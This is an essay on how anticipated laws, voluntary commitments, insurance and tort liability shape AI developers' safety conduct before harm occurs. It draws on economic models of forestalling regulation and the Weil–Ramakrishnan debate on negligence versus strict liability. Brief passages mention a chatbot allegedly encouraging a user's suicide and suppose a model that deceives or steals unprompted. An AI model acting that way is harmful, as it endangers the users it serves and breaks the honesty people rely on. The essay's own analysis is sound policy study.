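# How anticipated future regulation shapes AI developer conduct before any harm occurs

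## How a rule that does not yet exist can change conduct today

Companies sometimes change their conduct because they expect a new law or a lawsuit. On August 29, 2024, two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to let a US government institute test their new models. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill to set safety standards for powerful AI models, the day before. Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, called the companies' decision "a very standard response to expected regulation" in GZERO Media's *The Feds vs. California*.

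An anticipatory effect is a change in present conduct caused by expecting a future rule, penalty or lawsuit. Its size depends on the regulatory threat, which is the prospect, as the company sees it, that lawmakers will pass a binding rule and regulators will enforce it against the company. It depends most on the threat's credibility, meaning how likely the company thinks lawmakers and regulators are to carry it out. Restraint before any harm occurs is the clearest evidence of an anticipatory effect, because after an accident the company must also deal with victims, headlines and frightened customers, and it is hard to tell which of these changed its conduct.

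### The testing agreements of August 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release, do joint research with the companies on evaluating capabilities and risks, and give them feedback on possible safety improvements. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian think tank, complained to GZERO Media that the public did not know how much access the government had or whether it could ask for a delay.

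The one-day gap does not prove much about causes, since a memorandum with a federal agency takes longer than a day to negotiate. But SB 1047 had been before the California legislature for months, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) mentioned the growing push for regulation alongside the agreements on the day they were announced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level", and his company opposed the bill. Anthropic signed the same kind of memorandum, although it had said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its risks. Wanting to defeat the bill therefore explains OpenAI's decision to sign better than it explains Anthropic's.

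Earlier work by Thomas Lyon, an economist who studied why companies cut pollution when the law doesn't require it, complicates Albrecht's reading. In the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), Lyon argued that industries tend to regulate themselves when the threat of regulation is strong. He argued that US government agencies, by contrast, tend to set up voluntary programmes when there is no such threat, because political resistance has ruled out anything stronger. The memoranda fit both patterns, since California was close to a binding law and Congress had passed no statute on frontier safety.

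Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month later, but voluntary testing continued. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers for access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model. So SB 1047 alone cannot explain the practice. Testing was also easy for companies to keep up, so even quite a weak threat of regulation can be enough to make them agree to it. By November 2026 the renamed testing centre had a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no new public research, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

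### From a future rule to a present decision

The simplest reason to act on a rule before it exists is to avoid the cost of redesign. A developer that would have to rebuild its system when a rule arrives may build to the expected rule from the start. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* describes re-engineering AI systems as slow and expensive, and advises companies to deal with possible conflicts with regulation very early in investment planning.

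The same article summarises a survey experiment by Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb, who gave randomly chosen groups of business managers information about one of four things: a possible general AI law, agency rules for the managers' own industry, existing tort, labour and civil rights law, or data privacy law. All four treatments raised the importance that managers attached to AI safety and lowered the number of business processes in which they intended to adopt AI. The effects on other ethical concerns were not always statistically significant. In three of the four treatments, including the one about a possible AI law, managers shifted two to three percentage points of a hypothetical AI budget to strategy, mostly from staff training and bought-in software. The experiment measured stated intentions about adopting AI in a business, so it makes it plausible that news of a possible rule can change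 a company's budget, but it does not show whether such news would lead a frontier developer to hold back a model.

Restraint can also make a rule less likely or milder, which is called forestalling. After a toxic release from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US chemical manufacturers' association found that Americans trusted its industry about as little as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power. It then required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental commitments. Lyon's Cato Institute article lists forestalling government intervention among the programme's main aims, and quotes a past president of the association calling it "the industry's franchise to operate". If forestalling succeeds, the industry avoids the cost of a political fight and each company remains free to choose its own methods. But because Responsible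 Care followed a disaster, it illustrates the motive without showing that the expectation of regulation would have been enough on its own.

Some companies want the rule and act early to shape what it requires. DuPont was the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its CFC patents had expired and margins were low. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol called for a 50 percent cut in production by 1999. After new evidence of ozone damage in March 1988, DuPont offered to stop production entirely by 1999, and in June 1990 governments amended the treaty to require a full phase-out by 2000. DuPont had a substantial lead in substitutes and gained more than anyone from the stricter rule. According to Lyon, its offer worked as a signal to regulators. If one company could stop voluntarily, they could infer that forcing the others to stop would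 not cost much. Altman's preference for national testing is a much weaker example of the same behavior, since it concerned who should set the terms.

Courts can already order a company to pay for harm that its product causes, so a developer that expects lawsuits has a reason to spend on safety now, even without a new statute. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) identifies two weaknesses in this incentive. Victims may never sue, and the company may not have enough money to pay for all the harm. A company is judgment-proof to the extent that it could not pay, and damages beyond what it could pay do not deter it.

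Insurers and investors can pass the expectation of regulation on to a developer that would otherwise ignore it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that, if the law required frontier developers to carry insurance, the industry could regulate itself through its insurers. Insurers already often underwrite AI policies on the basis of simulation tests, which amount to an audit of the model, and can demand guardrails as a condition of coverage, as the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported in October 2026. But the coverage on offer is tiny compared with the potential liabilities. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, while insurers specialising in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions.

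Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI risks instead, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

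In the same stock-market filing, from October 2026, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI could trigger "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Shareholders who read this have a financial reason to care about rules that nobody has written yet, and about the conduct of Anthropic's rivals. The warning is weak evidence about conduct, though, because US securities law requires companies to disclose their risks whether or not they act on them.

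### The basic calculation

For a company that cares only about money, the threat of a penalty comes down to a product of four terms:

Expected present cost = (chance that the rule is enacted and enforced) × (chance of being caught) × (penalty) × (discount for delay)

Suppose the company puts the first chance at 0.5 and the second at 0.8, and expects a $1 billion penalty three years after the conduct, a delay called the enforcement lag. With a continuous discount rate of 10 percent a year, the last term is e^(−0.1 × 3), or about 0.741, so a dollar due in three years is worth about 74 cents today. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 × $1 billion × 0.741, or about $296 million. With these hypothetical numbers, the company would pay up to $296 million today for a precaution that removed the penalty altogether.

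The result depends more on the chance of enactment and enforcement than on the lag. Halving that chance halves the result, to $148 million, while doubling the lag to six years lowers it only to about $220 million. At this discount rate, a penalty must be almost seven years away to lose half its present value. Discounting alone is therefore a poor reason to think that slow courts cannot deter AI developers. An argument that they cannot needs another term in the product, usually the chance of a fast takeoff before the penalty is due.

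Forestalling affects the first term, the chance of a binding rule. If voluntary testing lowered that chance from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected cost would fall by about $59 million, even if the testing did nothing to bring the company closer to compliance. But a statute covers the whole industry, so every rival would get the same benefit without paying for the testing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that AI developers have a similar incentive to take too little care with safety in general, because one careless developer could wreck public trust in all of them while bearing only part of the loss. The chemical association avoided this problem by making restraint a condition of membership.

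For decisions made today, "penalty" mainly means the cost of refitting or withdrawing a model that is still in use when the rule takes effect, and damages under existing law. A developer seldom has to fear a fine under next year's law for what it does this year, because a new statute usually binds only conduct after it takes effect.

### Rules before harm and liability after it

An ex ante rule, such as a speed limit or a duty to test a model before release, applies before any harm has happened. Ex post liability applies after someone is hurt and sues, and a court decides who pays. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two by asking whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the company could pay in full for the harm, whether victims might fail to sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits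 ordinary accidents, and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation as well. In his model of the following year, using both is generally better than using either alone, because the regulator knows too little about the risk and companies may be unable to pay in full or may never be sued.

Liability and ex ante rules both depend on expectation, to different degrees. Liability prevents harm only if companies think about it in advance, because courts act after the harm has happened. Once in force, an ex ante rule can stop a release directly, for instance when a regulator refuses a licence. Before then, it too can affect conduct only through what companies expect. Even in force, a rule backed by fines rather than by inspection before release depends on how likely companies think they are to be caught.

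### Takeoff, and two meanings of "preemption"

Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff would take months or a few years, which is less time than legislatures and courts usually need to act. People most often imagine it happening through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. AI cannot yet do this, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. If a company can fall behind its own models, a court that acts several years late would fall much further behind.

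"Preemption" has one meaning in economics and another in law, and debates about AI rules use both. Economists say that a company preempts regulation when its voluntary restraint keeps lawmakers from acting. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this formally. Lawyers mean that one body of law displaces another, as when a federal statute overrides state laws on the same matter. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) also uses the word in a legal sense, proposing that compliance with safety standards should sometimes preempt tort liability so that unpredictable courts do not deter companies from useful activity. "Forestalling" is a clearer word for the economic sense, with "preemption" kept for the legal one. A developer may well want to forestall a strict federal law through voluntary measures and also want a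 mild federal law that preempts state laws.

### Where the main views part

Some argue that the threat of regulation produces real restraint, because companies will give up something now to avoid a worse law later. Others think the prospect of large damages in court will also make developers take more care. Sceptics reply that developers who expect a rule mostly adopt token measures, lobby, or rush to release before it arrives. Still others argue that a developer who expects a fast takeoff has little reason to fear a penalty years away, and even less if it expects to win a decisive advantage, a lead so large that neither rivals nor governments could constrain it.

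Researchers disagree about whether the threat of regulation changes companies' conduct or only its appearance. Maxwell and colleagues measured the threat by membership in conservation groups and found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals where it was greater. But in research summarised by Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz argue that companies may go beyond existing rules to weaken support for stricter ones, and *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) predicts that AI companies will reduce their formal exposure to a rule rather than their real impact. In all three accounts companies respond to the threat, but the accounts differ on how much safer the response makes the public.

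A threat of regulation also has to be credible. The chemical industry of the 1980s had reason to take the threat seriously because the government had already regulated it. AI developers face bills that may fail and voluntary accords that nobody enforces, so evidence from older industries applies to them only to the extent that they expect binding rules.

Even a credible threat of future fines could fail to deter developers who believe in a fast takeoff, because they may expect the fines to come only after AI has changed the world so much that fines might mean nothing. How much this belief weakens deterrence depends on how many decision-makers hold it, how soon they expect the takeoff, and whether they act on it when money is at stake.

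The remaining dispute is whether law can shorten the delay. One possible way is insurance, because premiums are due every year. Another is damages for near misses, which are small, compensable harms that show a much larger harm was possible. A developer could have to pay these damages while it still has competitors and can still lose in court.

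## The case that threatened rules bring real restraint

A company that restrains itself before any law requires it gives up money today. Maxwell and colleagues found that this can still benefit the company because getting a law passed takes effort. People who want a law must learn about the problem, find allies, agree on a remedy and lobby against an industry that lobbies back. If companies restrain themselves enough, the further improvement from a law is no longer worth that effort. The companies then avoid both the stricter rule and the political fight.

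### The order of moves

The model describes polluting companies in three stages. First, the companies choose a level of voluntary pollution control, which may be zero. Second, consumers, who want the product but dislike the pollution, see what the companies have done and decide whether to pay the cost of organising politically. If they organise, they lobby for stricter control while the companies lobby against it, and the outcome determines how much extra control the government requires. Third, the companies make and sell their goods, at a cost that rises with the total amount of control.

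The companies can work out in advance how consumers will respond. Consumers stay out of politics if:

Value to them of the voluntary level ≥ value of the level they would get by fighting − lobbying costs − organising costs

Companies voluntarily cut pollution by enough to prevent a political fight only if doing so leaves them more profit than the fight would. Both sides can benefit because a political fight costs money without reducing pollution. Consumers can therefore accept less pollution control than the law would have given them, since they save the cost of getting the law passed.

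Further voluntary control makes consumers better off whether or not they organise, but it helps them more if they don't, so restraint can deter a campaign.

The restraint must also be hard to reverse. Maxwell and colleagues assume that it is binding. A company may have built the controls into its production technology, for instance, or a logging company may have sold an environmental group the right to dictate how it cuts trees. If companies could drop the controls once the threat of a law was gone, consumers would have no reason to be satisfied with them.

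### A simplified example

Suppose, as an illustration not taken from the article, that a law would impose a standard of 100 and that each unit of restraint is worth one unit to the public. If companies have already reached a level v voluntarily, the public gains 100 − v from the law. This example does not include lobbying and assumes that the legal standard is fixed in advance.

If organising costs 40, the public will campaign only when 100 − v is greater than 40, so a voluntary level of 60 is enough to forestall the law. If organising costs 80, a level of 20 is enough. If it costs 100 or more, the companies don't have to do anything, because the public would not campaign even against an industry that showed no restraint.

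Companies restrain themselves less when legislation is harder to pass, because less restraint is then enough to prevent it. A hostile governor, a divided legislature or a subject that voters find hard to follow all make legislation harder to pass. An industry's good conduct is therefore a poor reason to stop threatening it with legislation, since the threat may be causing that conduct.

At the other extreme, very cheap organising can backfire. In the simplified example, an organising cost of 5 would push companies to 95, which they would still prefer to 100. In the full model, voluntary control can also raise the total level of control that a political fight would produce, so the level needed to keep consumers from organising may become too expensive. If it does, the companies give up on restraint and fight. For this reason, Maxwell and colleagues warn that public funding for consumer advocates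 can leave both sides worse off if it makes campaigning too easy.

### Whether everyone gains

Maxwell and colleagues show that, under one condition, companies and consumers are both better off when voluntary restraint forestalls a law than when companies show no restraint and the government regulates them. The companies must gain, because otherwise they would have chosen to fight. The consumers' gain is less obvious, because voluntary control makes them less willing to campaign and makes companies resist further control more strongly.

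The condition is that one side's lobbying has little effect on how much the other side achieves with an extra dollar of lobbying. Each unit of voluntary control then reduces the control that politics would add by less than one unit. If consumers still lobbied, they would end up with more total control than they would have without voluntary restraint, and they would spend less on lobbying to get it. Voluntary restraint therefore leaves consumers better off even if they lobby, and they would choose not to lobby only if that left them at least as well off.

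The simplified example lacks this effect, so the public only breaks even, because restraint of 60 at no cost is worth the same to it as restraint of 100 at a cost of 40. All the gain goes to the companies, which restrain themselves by 60 instead of 100.

"Better off" is a modest standard here because it compares voluntary restraint with the law that politics would actually have produced. Maxwell and colleagues find that this law is too weak, since consumers are numerous and each has a reason to let others pay for the lobbying. Voluntary restraint may be even further from the best level for society. In the example, a law worth 100 to the public leaves it with 20 after an organising cost of 80, so it loses nothing by accepting voluntary restraint worth 20. If laws cost nothing to pass, it would have received the full 100.

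### Bargaining with a regulator

Regulators sometimes explicitly offer companies a choice between accepting an agreement and risking a law. Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled this kind of bargain in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, the working paper behind their 1998 article. They found that with a single company, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, and that a higher chance of legislation generally leads to more pollution control under the agreement.

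Suppose a law would make a company cut its emissions by 100 tonnes at a cost of $10 million, and the law has a 50 percent chance of passing. Without an agreement, the regulator can expect a cut of 50 tonnes and the company can expect to pay $5 million. Now suppose an agreement would let the company choose its own methods and cut emissions for $80,000 a tonne instead of $100,000. The company could then cut 62.5 tonnes for $5 million, so any agreed cut between 50 and 62.5 tonnes would suit both sides. If the law's chance of passing rises to 80 percent, that range becomes 80 to 100 tonnes.

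Segerson and Miceli found that if legislation is likely enough, a voluntary agreement can produce the level of pollution control that is best for society, although nothing guarantees this. Their result supports the view that a credible threat of legislation achieves much of what a law would before anyone passes it.

But companies can influence the chance of legislation. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, modelled both the threatened law and its chance of adoption as outcomes rather than fixed assumptions. With the numbers above, a company whose lobbying cut the chance from 80 to 50 percent could then sign a much weaker agreement. A signed agreement may therefore reflect successful lobbying as much as a strong threat. It may even reflect the absence of a threat, as with the government programmes that Lyon described. He had already modelled that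 case in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000).

### When the threat falls on a whole industry

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) uses an example of two identical companies to study the free-rider problem, in which each company relies on its rivals to show restraint. Each company emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100 if it makes no cuts. The regulator wants to reduce total emissions from 20 to 16, and will tax both companies if they don't reach the target themselves.

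If both companies take part, each cuts its emissions to 8 units and earns $96. If only one takes part, it must cut to 6 units to reach the target alone. It then earns $84, while the other still earns $100. If neither takes part, the tax leaves each with $64. The table also shows the results for a stricter target of 12 units.

| What the companies do | Profits with a target of 16 units | Profits with a target of 12 units |
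|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | $96 each | $84 each |
| Only one restrains itself | $84 for that company, $100 for the other | $36 for that company, $100 for the other |
| Neither does, and the tax follows | $64 each | $36 each |

With the easier target, a company does better by restraining itself if its rival refuses to take part ($84 rather than $64), but prefers to free-ride if its rival does take part ($100 rather than $96). In the stable outcome, one company makes all the cuts and the industry still meets the target. This costs more than necessary, since total profits before tax are $184, compared with $192 when the companies share the cuts equally.

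The stricter target is much less certain to be met. A company that meets it alone earns $36, the same as under the tax, so it gains nothing by doing so. One company may still meet the target, but it is equally stable for both to refuse and accept the tax. An industry-wide threat therefore produces moderate restraint more reliably than restraint that would cost one company a great deal.

Dawson and Segerson extended the first result to larger industries and found that a group of companies would generally restrain itself while the rest free-rode. Maxwell and colleagues were less optimistic, finding that companies in their model forestall the law in fewer situations when they cannot coordinate. These companies still show some restraint, because when the level needed is low enough, each one knows that its own refusal would bring on the law. Segerson and Miceli also found that free-riding can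 make an agreement less likely.

### Threats as a tool of government

Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended government's deliberate use of threats in industries that are changing quickly. He had in mind warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which an agency tells companies what it wants and warns them of possible action. In a new industry, Wu argued, an agency knows too little to write a good rule, and a bad rule may last a long time. But if the agency does nothing, the industry may settle its norms before anyone has represented the public's interests. He thought threats much harder to justify in mature industries, where the facts are clearer. AI development fits his description of a suitable industry about as well as any.

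In *Legislative Threats*, Halfteck (2006) studied ten cases in which legislators pressed companies or institutions to change their conduct or face a hostile law. He found much to recommend such threats as a way of controlling behaviour. Companies know more about their own business than lawmakers do, so they may find a better solution than lawmakers would, and they can change it faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The threat is more credible if the legislator has committed to it in advance or has a reputation for carrying out threats.

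Halfteck nevertheless opposed legislative threats. A bill needs a majority, the president can veto it, and courts can review it once it is law. A legislator who gets the same result through a threat avoids all of this and shuts out colleagues who might have voted no. He argued that, in the long run, the damage to democratic government outweighs any gain in efficiency. He preferred statutes that focus on outcomes or risks, take effect after a delay and expire under certain conditions. Companies would still have time to adjust before the rule applied, but lawmakers would have voted on it first.

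Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, objected to Wu on similar grounds and compared agency threats to a protection racket. One of his cases began in 2004, when Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers in a speech to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use any application. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. Within a month the company promised to stop and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in a separate case that the FCC lacked jurisdiction over how Comcast, a much larger company, ran its internet service.

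Brito also argued that an agency doesn't have to choose between making a threat and doing nothing, since it can hold an inquiry or a workshop to gather the facts. Officials who know too little to write a sensible rule probably also know too little to make a sensible threat. Wu would presumably reply that a mistaken threat is easier to withdraw than a mistaken rule. Brito doubted this, because officials who care about their reputation may not want to back down.

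These objections are about whether threats are legitimate and wise, and they mostly assume that threats work. Madison River is some evidence that they do, because the company gave in to a demand that the FCC might not have been able to defend in court. But it gave in after an investigation had begun, so the case shows the effect of enforcement as well as expectation. And if an agency bypasses the courts with a threat that a judge later finds it had no power to carry out, companies will take its next threat less seriously.

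### What the model implies for AI developers

In AI, the public bears most of the organising cost. Maxwell and colleagues include in this cost the effort of understanding the harm and the possible remedies, and note that it is often very high when the science is incomplete. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, lists some unanswered questions about one danger, that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons: which steps it could make easier, for which weapons and for whom, and how anyone could tell that a particular model was capable of it. He thinks well-founded answers may have to wait until dangerous models already exist. Until then, people who want a law must campaign without those answers.

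Developers have less to learn because they know their own costs, and they are few enough to coordinate their lobbying easily. The model therefore predicts that AI developers can prevent a law with fairly modest restraint. They may need even less if the public overrates what they offer, as work by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz on modest voluntary programmes suggests.

Campaigning for regulation can become easier over time. The campaigners who got SB 1047 through California's legislature in 2024 did not have to start from nothing with the next bill. Better public information also helps, and Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the publication of toxic release data made campaigning easier for American environmental groups. By the same reasoning, a law that only made AI developers publish test results and report incidents could lead to more restraint than it required, because it would make a stricter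 law easier to campaign for.

It is less clear whether having only a few frontier developers encourages restraint. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written by Wildeford in February 2025, names eight companies with safety policies or commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. In such a small group, each company has more reason to think that its own refusal could lead to a law. But Maxwell and colleagues found that the number of companies can increase or reduce restraint, because it also affects how hard each side lobbies. They cite research by Arora and Cason suggesting that voluntary pollution control was less common in industries dominated by a few large companies.

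The kind of harm probably matters more than the number of companies. If a regulator cares about total pollution, one company can make up for another by cutting twice as much, but extra testing by a careful AI developer doesn't make a rival's dangerous model any safer. Voluntary restraint in AI would therefore remove the case for a law only if it included nearly every developer able to build such a model, so a single free-rider is a much bigger problem than in Dawson and Segerson's example.

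Wildeford describes competition between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by cutting corners whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none did. A credible threat of regulation can change these incentives. Dawson and Segerson's two companies would both go on polluting and earn $100 each if there were no threat of a tax, but under the threat, a company prefers to restrain itself if its rival won't. The threat of an AI law could have the same effect if developers expected the law to cost them more than restraint would, and if the willing developers could prevent it by restraining themselves, even if others did not. Coordination would also help, and Maxwell and colleagues argue that antitrust law should let companies agree on voluntary limits.

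Developers would also have to offer something they could not easily take back, which most AI commitments do not do. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and, as Wildeford notes, had dropped the promise by early 2025. A contract that gave an outside evaluator the right to block a model's release would be closer to what Maxwell and colleagues have in mind, because the developer could not undo it alone. Testing that leaves the release decision with the developer is a much smaller concession.

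Voluntary commitments may be harder to break than they look when they are made in public. Wildeford argues that backsliding can lead to public anger and government action, as long as people are paying attention. This is plausible, but it means that the strength of a commitment depends on the threat behind it. If lawmakers lose interest after companies make their promises, the companies have less reason to keep them.

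### Voluntary practice as a draft of later law

Voluntary practice can also give lawmakers tested practices to write into law. Karnofsky says regulators in older industries know fairly well what to measure. Nuclear regulators estimate the chances of a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core, and drug regulators measure a drug's effects on chosen indicators of health. AI has no comparable methods, and he thinks developing them through research alone could take decades.

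Karnofsky suggests that developers treat safety practices as they treat software, by releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong and revising it. His main example is the if-then commitment, a promise to adopt specific safeguards if a model turns out to have a specific dangerous capability. Google DeepMind described its own framework as exploratory when it published it in 2024. Karnofsky wants critics to focus less on the first versions' lack of rigour and more on how often companies improve them. He thinks policymakers should encourage this process instead of choosing between detailed rules and waiting.

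Wildeford describes how such practices could become law. First, a company writes an internal policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments and companies then agree on broader goals, as they did in the White House and Seoul commitments. As companies learn to meet those goals, the methods that work become normal practice. If too few companies follow these methods, or the methods prove too weak, lawmakers can make them compulsory and add further requirements. He points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations and federal regulators later built on them.

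Lawmakers benefit because they can see whether a requirement works before they impose it on everyone. Wildeford warns about untested rules using the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. A developer may also benefit, as DuPont did, if the law requires what the developer already does. Maxwell and colleagues leave this motive out of their model by assuming that all companies are identical.

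However, this argument is in tension with the logic of forestalling. Companies forestall a law by making it seem unnecessary, but a safety practice that works also shows that a law is feasible. Campaigners can organise more easily around a remedy that already exists, which makes the next law harder to forestall. A developer that wants to avoid regulation therefore has some reason to keep its commitments too vague for lawmakers to copy. Karnofsky concedes that existing commitments are often vague and short on justification, which he attributes to their being early attempts. His evidence fits both explanations. A better test would be whether companies make their commitments more precise as they gain experience.

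The other difficulty is how quickly AI improves. Aviation had decades to turn voluntary standards into law, but Wildeford observes that AI systems regularly go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. By the time lawmakers write a practice into law, developers may have tested it only on models much weaker than those the law has to cover. He concludes that governments may have to introduce binding rules earlier than usual and accept a greater risk of getting them wrong.

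## The case that expected liability makes developers careful

Liability can apply even if lawmakers don't know which safety practices to require. Tort law, which lets people sue over injuries other than breaches of contract, already covers AI developers and leaves them to work out how to avoid causing harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, sees this as liability's main advantage. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he argued that the companies have most of the expertise, but that even they don't yet know how to build safe systems.

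### How expected damages set the level of care

Suppose a model might cause an accident that would cost its victims $100 million, and its developer can make the accident less likely by paying for more testing.

| Spending on testing | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Testing plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | 6% | $6 million | $7 million |
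| $2 million | 4% | $4 million | $6 million |
| $3 million | 3.5% | $3.5 million | $6.5 million |

If the first million dollars of testing prevents $4 million of expected harm, the second prevents $2 million and the third prevents only $500,000, a developer that has to pay for all the harm will stop after spending $2 million on testing, which is also the best level for society. In general, if x is spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and L the loss it causes, the developer minimises x + p(x)L. The minimum comes where −p′(x)L = 1, the point at which one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

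If the developer cared only about money and expected to pay nothing in damages, it would not test at all. If it expected only a third of the victims to sue, it would stop after spending $1 million on testing, because a second million would save it only about $667,000.

A careful developer may also delay a release. Weil told AXRP that if a company thinks releasing a system today carries a one in a million chance of human extinction, he wants it to wait six months for better tools to inspect the system. Companies make such decisions before any trial, and Weil (2024) wrote in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the expectation of liability, not the actual awards, has to shape them. There might be few lawsuits if liability worked perfectly.

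Economists often prefer to tax a dangerous activity, and Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax, but he thinks a tax is a poor fit for AI. Nobody can reliably measure in advance how dangerous each AI system is, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage. A victim can also often identify the AI system that did the harm, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide.

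### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples.

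Negligence and strict liability can produce the same amount of testing. If courts in the example above treat $2 million of testing as reasonable care, a developer under negligence will spend that much, because it then owes nothing for any accident that still happens. A developer under strict liability will also spend $2 million, because that is its cheapest option, but it also expects to pay $4 million in damages. The expected damages affect whether it releases the model. If the model would earn $3 million before these costs, the developer makes $1 million by releasing it under negligence and expects to lose $3 million under strict liability.

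Negligence is also hard to prove, because the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil doubts that victims can often do this when nobody knows how to make the systems safe. He told AXRP that courts ask whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. He expects that they likewise won't ask whether building a powerful model was worth the risk. A victim might still win a case against Meta, for instance, if it skipped a standard precaution that Anthropic and Google DeepMind took. Product liability would not help much, because a claim over a faulty design usually requires proof that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

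A victim who shows that the developer should have tested more must also prove causation, meaning that more testing would have prevented the injury. This is difficult because the developer might have run the extra tests, found nothing and released the same model.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks Weil underrates negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he points out that courts can find a company negligent for selling a product too dangerous to sell at all, as Pennsylvania's supreme court said of harmful drugs in 2014. Courts also relax the rules on causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks that defence would invite punitive damages, which a court awards on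 top of compensation.

The lawsuits so far give Ramakrishnan some support. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan also proposes that egregious behaviour by a model, such as encouraging suicide, should be enough to bring a case before a jury without further evidence of carelessness. But juries can easily recognise failures of this kind. A developer that had run every known test before an unforeseen disaster would be harder to sue for negligence, so Weil's argument is stronger in such a case.

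A negligence rule also strengthens deterrence by giving victims more reason to investigate how a company made its decisions, since they must prove carelessness. The findings can damage the company's reputation. Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies suggesting that reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they lose. If so, the prospect of lawsuits can make companies careful even when they expect to pay little in damages.

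Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about useful models that people might misuse. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the damage when a criminal uses code its model wrote, but receives only part of the benefit when other people use the same code. The developer may therefore block that code. Weil would use subsidies to reward AI's wider benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to block the code. His objection is weaker for a model that deceives or steals without being told to, since the public loses little when developers suppress that behaviour.

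### When the harm is larger than the company

A company worth $100 billion, whose model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, could pay for only a tenth of that harm:

Expected loss to society = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Expected loss to the company = 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

A $3 billion precaution that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society but would lose money for the company's shareholders. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Shavell. The company also has no financial reason to care how far the harm might exceed $100 billion. If the possible harm rose to $5 trillion, society's expected loss would be $50 billion, but the company's would still be $1 billion. Some companies in other industries have made the problem worse by moving their assets out of victims' reach.

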